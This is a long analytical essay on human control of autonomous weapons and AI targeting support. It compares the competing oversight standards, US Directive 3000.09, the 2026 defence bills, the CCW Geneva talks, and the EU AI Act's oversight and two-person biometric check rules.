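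The survey is good evidence about angry, exhausted troops at close quarters, but weaker evidence about an officer who approves targets at a headquarters. Asaro points out that remote control already removes much of the fear without handing the decision to a machine. The survey also covers only humans, not the machines they are being compared with. Arkin predicts in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots will outperform soldiers in narrow settings, "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and has since said that he would not oppose a ban if machines failed to reduce civilian deaths.

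The argument that human decisions are too slow is strongest for defensive weapons like the C-RAM gun, which cannot protect anyone if it has to wait for a person to make a considered decision. Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, expects that some air combat will also often leave too little time for a person to decide.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood describes an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, that is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes objects such as mops for weapons. Wood argues that the attacker would be legally obliged to use the drone, since the law requires the means that harms civilians least. One might object that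 the drone targets civilians whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that the attacker aims at the command centre either way, and that a bomb cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all.

The example makes a persuasive case for the drone over the bomb, but it leaves out a third option, the same drone with an operator who sees each target before the drone fires. If the link to the operator works and the delay does not ruin the attack, the rule that favours the drone over the bomb also favours adding the operator, because the operator can tell a mop from a rifle.

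Wood (2026) goes further and argues that a person in the loop can have less control than a person outside it. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. Suppose an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this and launches it at night, far from any building site, has extended their will, even if they cannot recall the weapon. Analysts who defer to a ranked list of targets have offloaded theirs onto the system, and Wood calls such people "meat-robots pressing buttons". In his view, the two-second clerk therefore has less control than the commander.

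Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch. Control in advance also weakens the longer a weapon searches, because the commander's information about the area goes out of date. A commander who takes the place, time and target from software has also offloaded the decision.

### A machine that beats every crew

Should a person still decide whether to strike if a machine would make fewer unlawful strikes? Suppose that a machine makes 2 unlawful strikes in every 1,000, while the best human crew, with the same targets and information, makes 6. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure, and a good record in the desert may not carry over to a city, but assume that these figures hold for the operation in question.

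Premise 2 of the argument from legal judgement fails here, because the machine gets better results than people who interpret the law, but premise 3 is unaffected. Asaro says explicitly that even a measurably better process needs human review, and that the better machine should advise the person. But a crew that often overrules the machine might push the rate back up towards 6. If Wood is right, a commander's judgement before launch is enough to satisfy the law in war. That leaves a duty for somebody to judge the operation and, in policing, the individual case.

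The argument from responsibility also still holds, because someone must answer for the two unlawful strikes. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb, but this doesn't settle who is to blame if the child kills the wrong person. However, most of Sparrow's critics would be satisfied if a commander accepted responsibility beforehand, even if no one approved each strike.

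The argument from dignity also survives, because it never depended on accuracy. But insisting on the crew means four more unlawful strikes in every 1,000, and the victims of those strikes also had dignity. Sparrow rejects such comparisons, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow suggests that the proper standard is perfection. That is a reasonable standard for blaming someone, but it is less helpful for choosing between a machine and a crew when neither meets it.

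A machine that is better on average may still make mistakes that a person would spot, so whether human review reduces errors is an open question. A reviewer who never spots any should be removed. But if a reviewer with a veto recognises that one of the two unlawful targets is carrying a folded umbrella and not a rifle, the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000, which is better than the machine or the reviewer achieves alone. If the same reviewer also refuses 100 lawful strikes, some of them against rocket launchers that are about to fire, this endangers the people in range of the rockets.

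Restraint is the reason for requiring a human decision that depends least on the machine's record, because 1,000 lawful strikes can still widen a war. The decision to attack across a border is political, however well the machine recognises targets.

The claim that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians depends on present technology, as does much of the case for a human reviewer. A requirement based only on these arguments will need rewriting as the software improves.

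### Which rule each argument supports

The arguments are often listed together as if they supported the same rule, but they call for different people to do different things.

| Argument | Rule it supports | Does the two-second clerk satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Someone who knows the law judges the attack before launch or, in policing, the individual case | No |
| Responsibility | A named commander accepts responsibility before use | Not unless the clerk can fairly take the blame |
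| Dignity | A person considers each human target, or states ban machines that select people | No |
| Error-catching | A skilled reviewer has time, independent information and a veto | No |
| Restraint | A senior leader approves any step that could widen the conflict, and the other side does the same | It delays the strike by two seconds |

These jobs can interfere with each other when one person does them all. A commander who answers for every strike cannot also examine each one at the pace of the Iran campaign. Blaming the reviewer for mistakes may make the review worse because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, an operator who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the AI. It is probably better to have the commander answer for the result and to have someone else look for errors, without harm to that person's career when they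 refuse a target.

If dignity requires that a person single out each human target, then no human review can make a machine's selection acceptable, however skilled the reviewer, and a ban on weapons that select human targets follows. The ban could still allow weapons that only intercept missiles. The responsibility argument permits much more. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that American policy does not require a human in the loop. That policy is compatible with the responsibility argument as long as a commander answers for each use.

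The model clause is based mostly on catching errors and respecting dignity, which are the reasons to show a person each target and set a minimum review time. Responsibility doesn't justify either requirement, but it would justify naming the commander who will answer for the strike, which the clause doesn't do.

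## Meaningful human control and its rivals in military rules

There are three competing phrases for the military standard of human involvement in the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 put forward "meaningful human control" in 2013. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A draft that states have been discussing in Geneva calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

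A weapon that its users did not understand would be hard to defend under "meaningful human control" or any of its rival phrases. The differences between them appear when a person launches a weapon and leaves it to find its own target.

### The phrases word by word

Control is about what a person can make the weapon do, while judgement is about what the person decides and why. A commander uses judgement when she studies a valley, concludes that a loitering munition would be lawful there and launches it, but she has little control over it once an enemy jams its link. Article 36 asks for control, the United States asks for judgement, and the Geneva draft includes both.

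The choice of adjective also matters, because "meaningful" sets a minimum below which a person's involvement does not count, while "appropriate" sets none. A US government paper from 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. "Context-appropriate" is similarly flexible, but since the Geneva phrase includes control, a state would find it harder to argue that the appropriate amount is zero.

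The American wording mainly places demands on designers, who must make weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgement. If a clerk chooses to spend only two seconds on each decision, the equipment still allows judgement, so it meets the design standard. US policy also expects people to use the weapon with appropriate care. The clerk fails to meet that expectation, but the weapon stays in service.

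The phrases also cover different periods. Article 36 ties control to individual attacks, so one approval cannot cover a week of fighting. "The use of force" can mean one shot or a whole deployment. Supporters of the Geneva phrase want it to apply from a weapon's design to its use, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on the American position from the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US military academy at West Point.

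In 2016 Article 36 divided its standard of meaningful human control into four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time. Someone must be accountable for the result. The Geneva expert group's 2023 report listed more concrete measures, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation.

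| Standard | Before an attack | During it | After it | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The user understands the weapon, the aim and the surroundings | A person can intervene in time | Someone answers for the attack | A missile fired at a target that a person has identified; a defensive gun, if its limits are tight |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Testing, training and a decision that the use is lawful | The weapon keeps to the commander's limits, or else stops or asks for input | Commanders and operators answer under existing law | Both of these, and weapons that choose their own targets after launch |
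| Context-appropriate human judgment and control | Careful design, testing and limits on targets, time and area | As much control as the circumstances call for | People remain responsible | Both of these, and perhaps a weapon that searches a small, empty area |

Under the American standard, the armed forces could use the loitering munition that spends 40 minutes searching a valley for radar trucks, even if nobody can call it back, provided that it has passed its reviews and a commander has judged the launch lawful. The munition would probably not meet Article 36's standard, because nobody could intervene in time if an ambulance parked beside the truck. The Geneva phrase gives no clear answer, because the short search and small area count in the munition's favour and the lack of a picture counts against it. Two states could therefore accept the same text and only one of them field the weapon.

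American officials object to any fixed threshold. According to the Lieber Institute, they reason that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in constant manual mode and slow them down against fast-moving threats. This overstates what Article 36 asks for, since none of its four elements requires anyone to steer the weapon by hand. In the commentary's example, an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. Software tracks the vessel and nearby boats, and the operator makes a judgement before authorising the attack. That would probably satisfy all three standards, so it doesn't show why the extra flexibility is needed. A better case for flexibility is the C-RAM gun, which has to fire within seconds.

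### Tracking and tracing

None of the three phrases explains what makes control real. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful control.

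1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there is a good reason not to attack, the system does not attack.
2. Tracing: at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others can fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a missile hit a school near an Iranian military base during the Iran war, killing 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker attributes the strike to outdated information in the Maven targeting system. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was no longer part of it by 2016.

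If Baker is right, the strike fails the tracking condition. The best possible reason not to attack the building had existed for about ten years, but the building's entry as a target never changed in response. The failure extends beyond the software, because the system includes the people who maintained the database and the officers who reviewed the target. Adding another person to the loop would have helped only if that person had a newer source than the database.

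Tracing is harder to settle. The people who kept the database may not have known how quickly its entries could lead to strikes, and the officer who approved the target may not have known how old the entry was. Baker blames both those who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly. The strike traces to a senior officer if that officer knew some entries were years out of date and set the pace of the campaign anyway. If each person knew only one part, the strike traces to nobody and fails this condition too.

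A system can meet either condition without the other. In the version with the senior officer, somebody can answer for the strike even though the system did not respond to a decisive reason. If the software had instead dropped the school from its list because of some pattern in the traffic outside, it would have responded to the right facts, but nobody would have understood it well enough to explain the change or answer for it.

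Neither condition requires a person to press a button. A defensive gun could meet them if its crew understands it and it reliably avoids firing at airliners. The two-second clerk's headquarters could fail both conditions. The account supports Nathan Wood's view that a commander can exercise control before launch, but it is stricter than his about what happens afterward, because a munition that cannot detect the ambulance stops tracking the relevant reasons in mid-flight. An artillery shell cannot detect an ambulance either, but it lands within a minute or so, which leaves little time for the reasons to change.

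The account is less useful as a legal text. It is unclear whose reasons a weapon should track, and a weapon can follow a commander's unlawful order perfectly. Engineers can also test a weapon only against reasons somebody has thought of. The two conditions would be easier to use for investigating a strike than for certifying a weapon beforehand.

### US Directive 3000.09

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how advanced the technology is. Its autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapon systems correspond roughly to people being out of, on and in the loop, respectively. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.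 They include "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target a person has identified.

The phrase "target groups" makes the semi-autonomous category broad. An officer who approves a list of 80 targets with one signature has arguably selected a group, so the weapons that then strike those targets would count as semi-autonomous.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, despite several news reports that it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement over the use of force means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The Lieber Institute reads more into the standard, including an ability to intervene and override when necessary. The first, narrower reading fits the directive better, because the directive allows a category of weapons that need no further intervention.

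In practice, most of the directive's requirements apply before an attack. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or request more input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Testers must retest the weapon after any change to how it operates, including changes from machine learning.

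Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points.

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

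Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming munitions and other objects, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The C-RAM gun falls under the exemption for defensive systems, which is sensible because it targets shells rather than people.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or any system that is not a weapon. Maven is not a weapon, so the directive gives the senior reviewers no role in approving software that ranks a thousand trucks for an officer to select.

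The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has left this power in place but requires the department to report its use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how lawmakers added one reporting duty a year through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive. The 2025 act adds a yearly report, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. The 2026 act adds a requirement to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this provision does not oblige the department to report that a waiver has run past its expected end.

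On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed, which someone could do after a strike as well as before it.

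The update was due by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for tightening the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. No revised text appears to have become public since, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, which is one reason some senators want the standard in a statute.

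### The 2026 defence bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill in June 2026, by 18 votes to 9. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene in or end its use of force. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

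The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a central record of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The Arms Control Association notes that much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

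"Ultimate human responsibility" comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, substantial parts of which the committee adopted. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) defines it as the ability to exercise "informed human agency" to understand the setting in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure it complies with the law. This definition is closer to meaningful human control than the directive is. The bill would also bar the armed forces from fielding a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of testing certifies that it meets the standard.

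The bill's qualifications weaken many of its requirements. The design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that builds a munition without a radio link could argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design. The bill also defines force as kinetic, which excludes a cyberattack that switches off a power station. Its firmest requirement may be to keep records, including of what the operators did, that are good enough for a review after the engagement.

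According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order by preventing the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. A statute would outrank a directive, but the present directive already allows that chain to continue without people after launch, and a law that repeats "appropriate levels" would not by itself change that.

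The House committee's draft would instead give the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Identifying these people answers the argument from responsibility more directly than the Senate draft does. It would also help with tracing, provided that they understand the system.

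A motion to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such motions need 60 votes. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had still not moved past committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

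A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers. Its titles on procurement and research contain sections on autonomy in unmanned ships, autonomous defences against small drones, and drone formations, but no section heading in those two titles mentions human judgement or responsibility for force. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules in later titles, where Congress put the comparable provisions of the 2026 act, including the one on waivers. The committee drafts are evidence of what lawmakers wanted in June, and the law may turn out differently.

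### Decision support and ordinary staff work

The House committee also wants to close the gap that leaves out Maven. Its draft would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the guidelines would cover software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change".

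If the aim is human judgement over force, the change makes sense, because a standard that begins with the weapon applies too late. If the American phrase were applied to decision support, designers would have to let officers judge the list as well as the strike. Officers would need to see why a building is on the list, how old the information is and what the software left out. Under such a rule, they might have noticed that the school should not have been on the list.

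The obvious objection is that the wording covers much more than Maven. Staff officers prepare decisions about force all day, and nearly everything they use supports those decisions in some way. A weather forecast helps them decide when aircraft take off, and a fuel calculation helps them decide which ones. A language model that shortens 60 pages of overnight reports to two influences what the general decides after reading the summary. If every such tool needed testing, training and approval like a weapon's, headquarters would either stop using them or sign the forms without reading them, which would add another layer of nominal supervision.

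The draft partly addresses this, since it calls for guidelines and does not automatically send each tool through the senior review. Drafters could also limit the rule to software that names or ranks a target, proposes a weapon or estimates civilian harm, which would exclude the weather forecast. The summary of overnight reports would remain a hard case, because a model that leaves out the one line identifying a building as a school has affected the choice of target without naming one.

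Clark gives a reason not to treat such software as ordinary staff work. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. Software may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its result. Replacing 20 planners with a program therefore removes the checks, even if the plan looks the same. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, also favours oversight by Congress, but he worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. A yearly review, like the one the president ordered for the directive, would partly address that concern.

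### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts made up of government delegations. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. It has since worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as the talks continue.

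The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, called on the treaty's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The resolution describes the human role cautiously, stressing "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" without using the words "control" or "judgment", so states on both sides of the argument could accept that line.

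The disagreement became public in March 2026, when more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or of context-appropriate human judgement and control. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes a person's state of mind, so an officer who sincerely trusted a bad target list could claim to have met the standard.

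According to the Lieber Institute, the United States opposes new binding rules for three reasons. It argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would hold back armed forces whose enemies accept none, and that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons are already accountable. In a 2018 paper, the US government also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. Russia also holds that existing law governs these weapons, and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

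Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The legal news service Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

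The claim that existing law suffices is right about the duties but weak on how people are to carry them out. The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not settle how long a weapon may search by itself. The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets took place under this law. The Lieber Institute, which is sympathetic to the American position, concedes that such cases show how flexible judgement can turn into nominal oversight. It recommends minimum review procedures, more explainable software and stricter control for high-risk functions. A state that accepts these measures has accepted much of what supporters of meaningful human control mean by the term.

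The American worry about enemies is more serious, but it supports including Russia, China and the United States in any agreement. Including them is the main reason to negotiate in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) despite its consensus rule.

That rule decided the outcome in 2026. In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down. The treaty's review conference followed in November. Løvold supports a treaty, but his account of the last days describes precisely how the wording changed.

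1. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states were willing to do it in one year.
2. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" stood in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
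4. At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, because the group previously had to prepare elements for an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But the consensus rule still lets Russia and the United States block the result.

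Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside Geneva. They could write a treaty among themselves with a stronger standard than Russia or the United States would accept in Geneva. The treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined.

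## Human oversight rules for police, border and cyber operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes what a human overseer must be able to do in more detail than any of the military standards. It applies to police forces and border agencies but not to armies. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by purpose. The listed police uses include lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence and estimating whether someone will reoffend, according to *Annex I* from Statewatch, a European civil liberties group. The border uses include surveillance towers that flag people so that agents can respond, according to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*. The model clause left open whether sending an agent to look at a group of people is a serious action, but the Commission considers an alert that triggers a patrol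 enough to make the tower high-risk.

The Act also covers decision support, which most rules on autonomous weapons leave out. Listed software can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence a decision, which is close to the test in the US House committee's draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show how to apply such a test. Software that translates an asylum interview or summarises it neutrally counts as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case does not qualify for the exemption, and neither does any listed system that profiles people. This distinction would help to separate targeting tools from ordinary staff work, although summaries would remain hard to classify.

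### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act calls the company that makes a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a police force, its deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns design. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists.

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally.
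2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely.

The abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the case. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

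Articles 14 and 26 may not stop a clerk from approving an alert every two seconds. A provider could meet Article 14 by giving the clerk a clear screen, a manual and a stop button. Article 26 is harder to meet, because a clerk whose superior demands 1,800 approvals an hour hardly has the authority to refuse or the support to do the job properly. But neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of alerts per person, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. The logs would at least show an investigator how quickly the clerk approved alerts.

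### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means searching a database to recognise people by their faces or other bodily features, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page explains that police who follow a suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his jacket do not trigger the rule, because they are not using bodily features.

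Under an explanatory note in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the two people who carry out the check may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record what each decided. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The divided arrangement in the Croydon trial could therefore meet the rule if the remote staff and the officer on the street each checked the match.

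The value of a second officer depends on the two checks being made "separately". Suppose that each officer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm about one false match in 100. If the second officer sees the first officer's confirmation and simply agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. Even with careful officers, the true rate would probably lie between these two, because a close resemblance may fool both of them. The Act does not require the deployer to hide the first officer's answer from the second, though it would be sensible to do so.

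The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". This exception needs a basis in law, so a police chief or shift supervisor cannot drop the second check on their own authority. But Article 14 does not define what would make the check disproportionate or limit the exception to emergencies, so a parliament could apparently remove the second check for a whole border service. Since police and border agencies are among the main users of remote identification, the exception could cover most of the cases in which a false match leads to a stop or an arrest.

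### What applies in late 2026

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on live remote identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
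| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Apply, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities | Have applied since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, including the two-person check, for the listed police and border uses | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems, if their design has not changed significantly | Compliance due by 2 August 2030 |

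Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin in practice only once a country has set up its authority. The training rule now in force is also much weaker than Article 26. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The 2030 date matters most for police and border agencies. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before December 2027, the delay also covers later units of that model as long as the design stays the same. A border agency could install a camera of that model in 2029 and not have to provide the two-person check until August 2030.

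The ban that already applies allows police to use live recognition only for certain purposes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, normally in advance.

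A looser rule, one of the postponed duties, covers searches of recorded footage. When police look for a particular suspect or convicted offender, they will have to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making the first identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the data. They may never rely solely on the software's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

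Until the postponed duties start, older EU data protection law offers partial protection. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, but it allows exceptions and does not require two reviewers.

### Military and national security exemptions

Article 2 of the Act has a much broader exemption than the one for the two-person check. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the text, which excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever does the work. The exemption therefore also covers a private contractor that runs targeting software for an army. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, but the legal text also exempts systems based on their use. An intelligence service that buys ordinary commercial face recognition and uses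 it only for national security is exempt, even though the product was not designed for that purpose.

Whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers a piece of software depends on how it is used. A European army could use Maven to find enemy vehicles without meeting any of Article 14's requirements, but the Act would apply if a border agency used it to find people crossing a frontier. *Recital 24* justifies the military exemption by the division of powers in the EU treaties and by the fact that public international law governs defence.

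The boundary is hardest to draw around terrorism. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A police unit that uses cameras to look for a suspected bomber could plausibly describe its work as either. If the work counts as public security, the unit has to meet the Act's requirements, with or without the two-person check, but if it counts as national security, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply.

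The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention requires states to have adequate oversight of AI systems, but it has similar exemptions. It does not cover national defence at all. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

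Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch, objects that constraints seem to weaken as the danger to human rights grows. It cites a study of 14 African countries in which seven had data protection laws with national security exceptions. The objection is fair about procedures, because humanitarian law and human rights law still bind an exempt agency but don't specify how many people must check a match or what training they need. A defence ministry could adopt the two-person check as its own policy without accepting the rest of the Act.

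### A match at a border crossing

Suppose a woman lands in an EU country in 2028 and steps up to an automated passport gate. The gate is a new model, so the high-risk duties apply to it in full.

1. The gate compares her face with the photograph on her passport's chip. This only confirms that the passport is hers, so the two-person check does not apply.
2. The gate also compares her face with a database of wanted people. The Commission's draft guidelines treat this second search as remote identification.
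3. The software reports a possible match with a fugitive. Nobody may act on it yet.
4. An officer compares the two photographs, looks for differences and records a decision.
5. A second officer does the same separately.
6. If either rejects the match, the border service may not act on it. The officers may still ask her the questions they could ask any traveller.
7. If both confirm it, they may take her aside to check her identity by other means, such as fingerprints. An arrest needs its own legal ground, for example a valid warrant.

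If the gate stays locked at step 3 because of the match, the border service has arguably acted on the match before anyone has checked it. The service could avoid this by having the officers answer within the few seconds the gate normally takes, or by letting the gate open into a hall where staff are waiting.

Step 2 is uncertain because remote identification normally means that the person is not actively involved. The guidelines count visitors to a public event as actively involved if they enter a fenced area and knowingly face a scanner that searches a terrorist watchlist, so the two-person check would not apply to them. The difference may be that these visitors know about the watchlist search, whereas the traveller faces the camera only to have her passport checked. If so, a border agency might try to avoid the rule by putting up a sign. The guidelines say that informing people is not enough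 by itself, but the final version ought to explain why the two cases differ.

If national law considers the two-person check disproportionate at the border, step 5 no longer applies, and one officer can confirm the match and take the woman aside. But Article 14(5) doesn't require even that one confirmation, because the exception removes the requirement of separate verification and puts nothing in its place. The general duty to have a competent overseer who can disregard the output still applies, as do the limits on automated decisions in data protection law. A country that uses the exception should therefore write into its own law that one trained officer must confirm every match before anyone acts on it.

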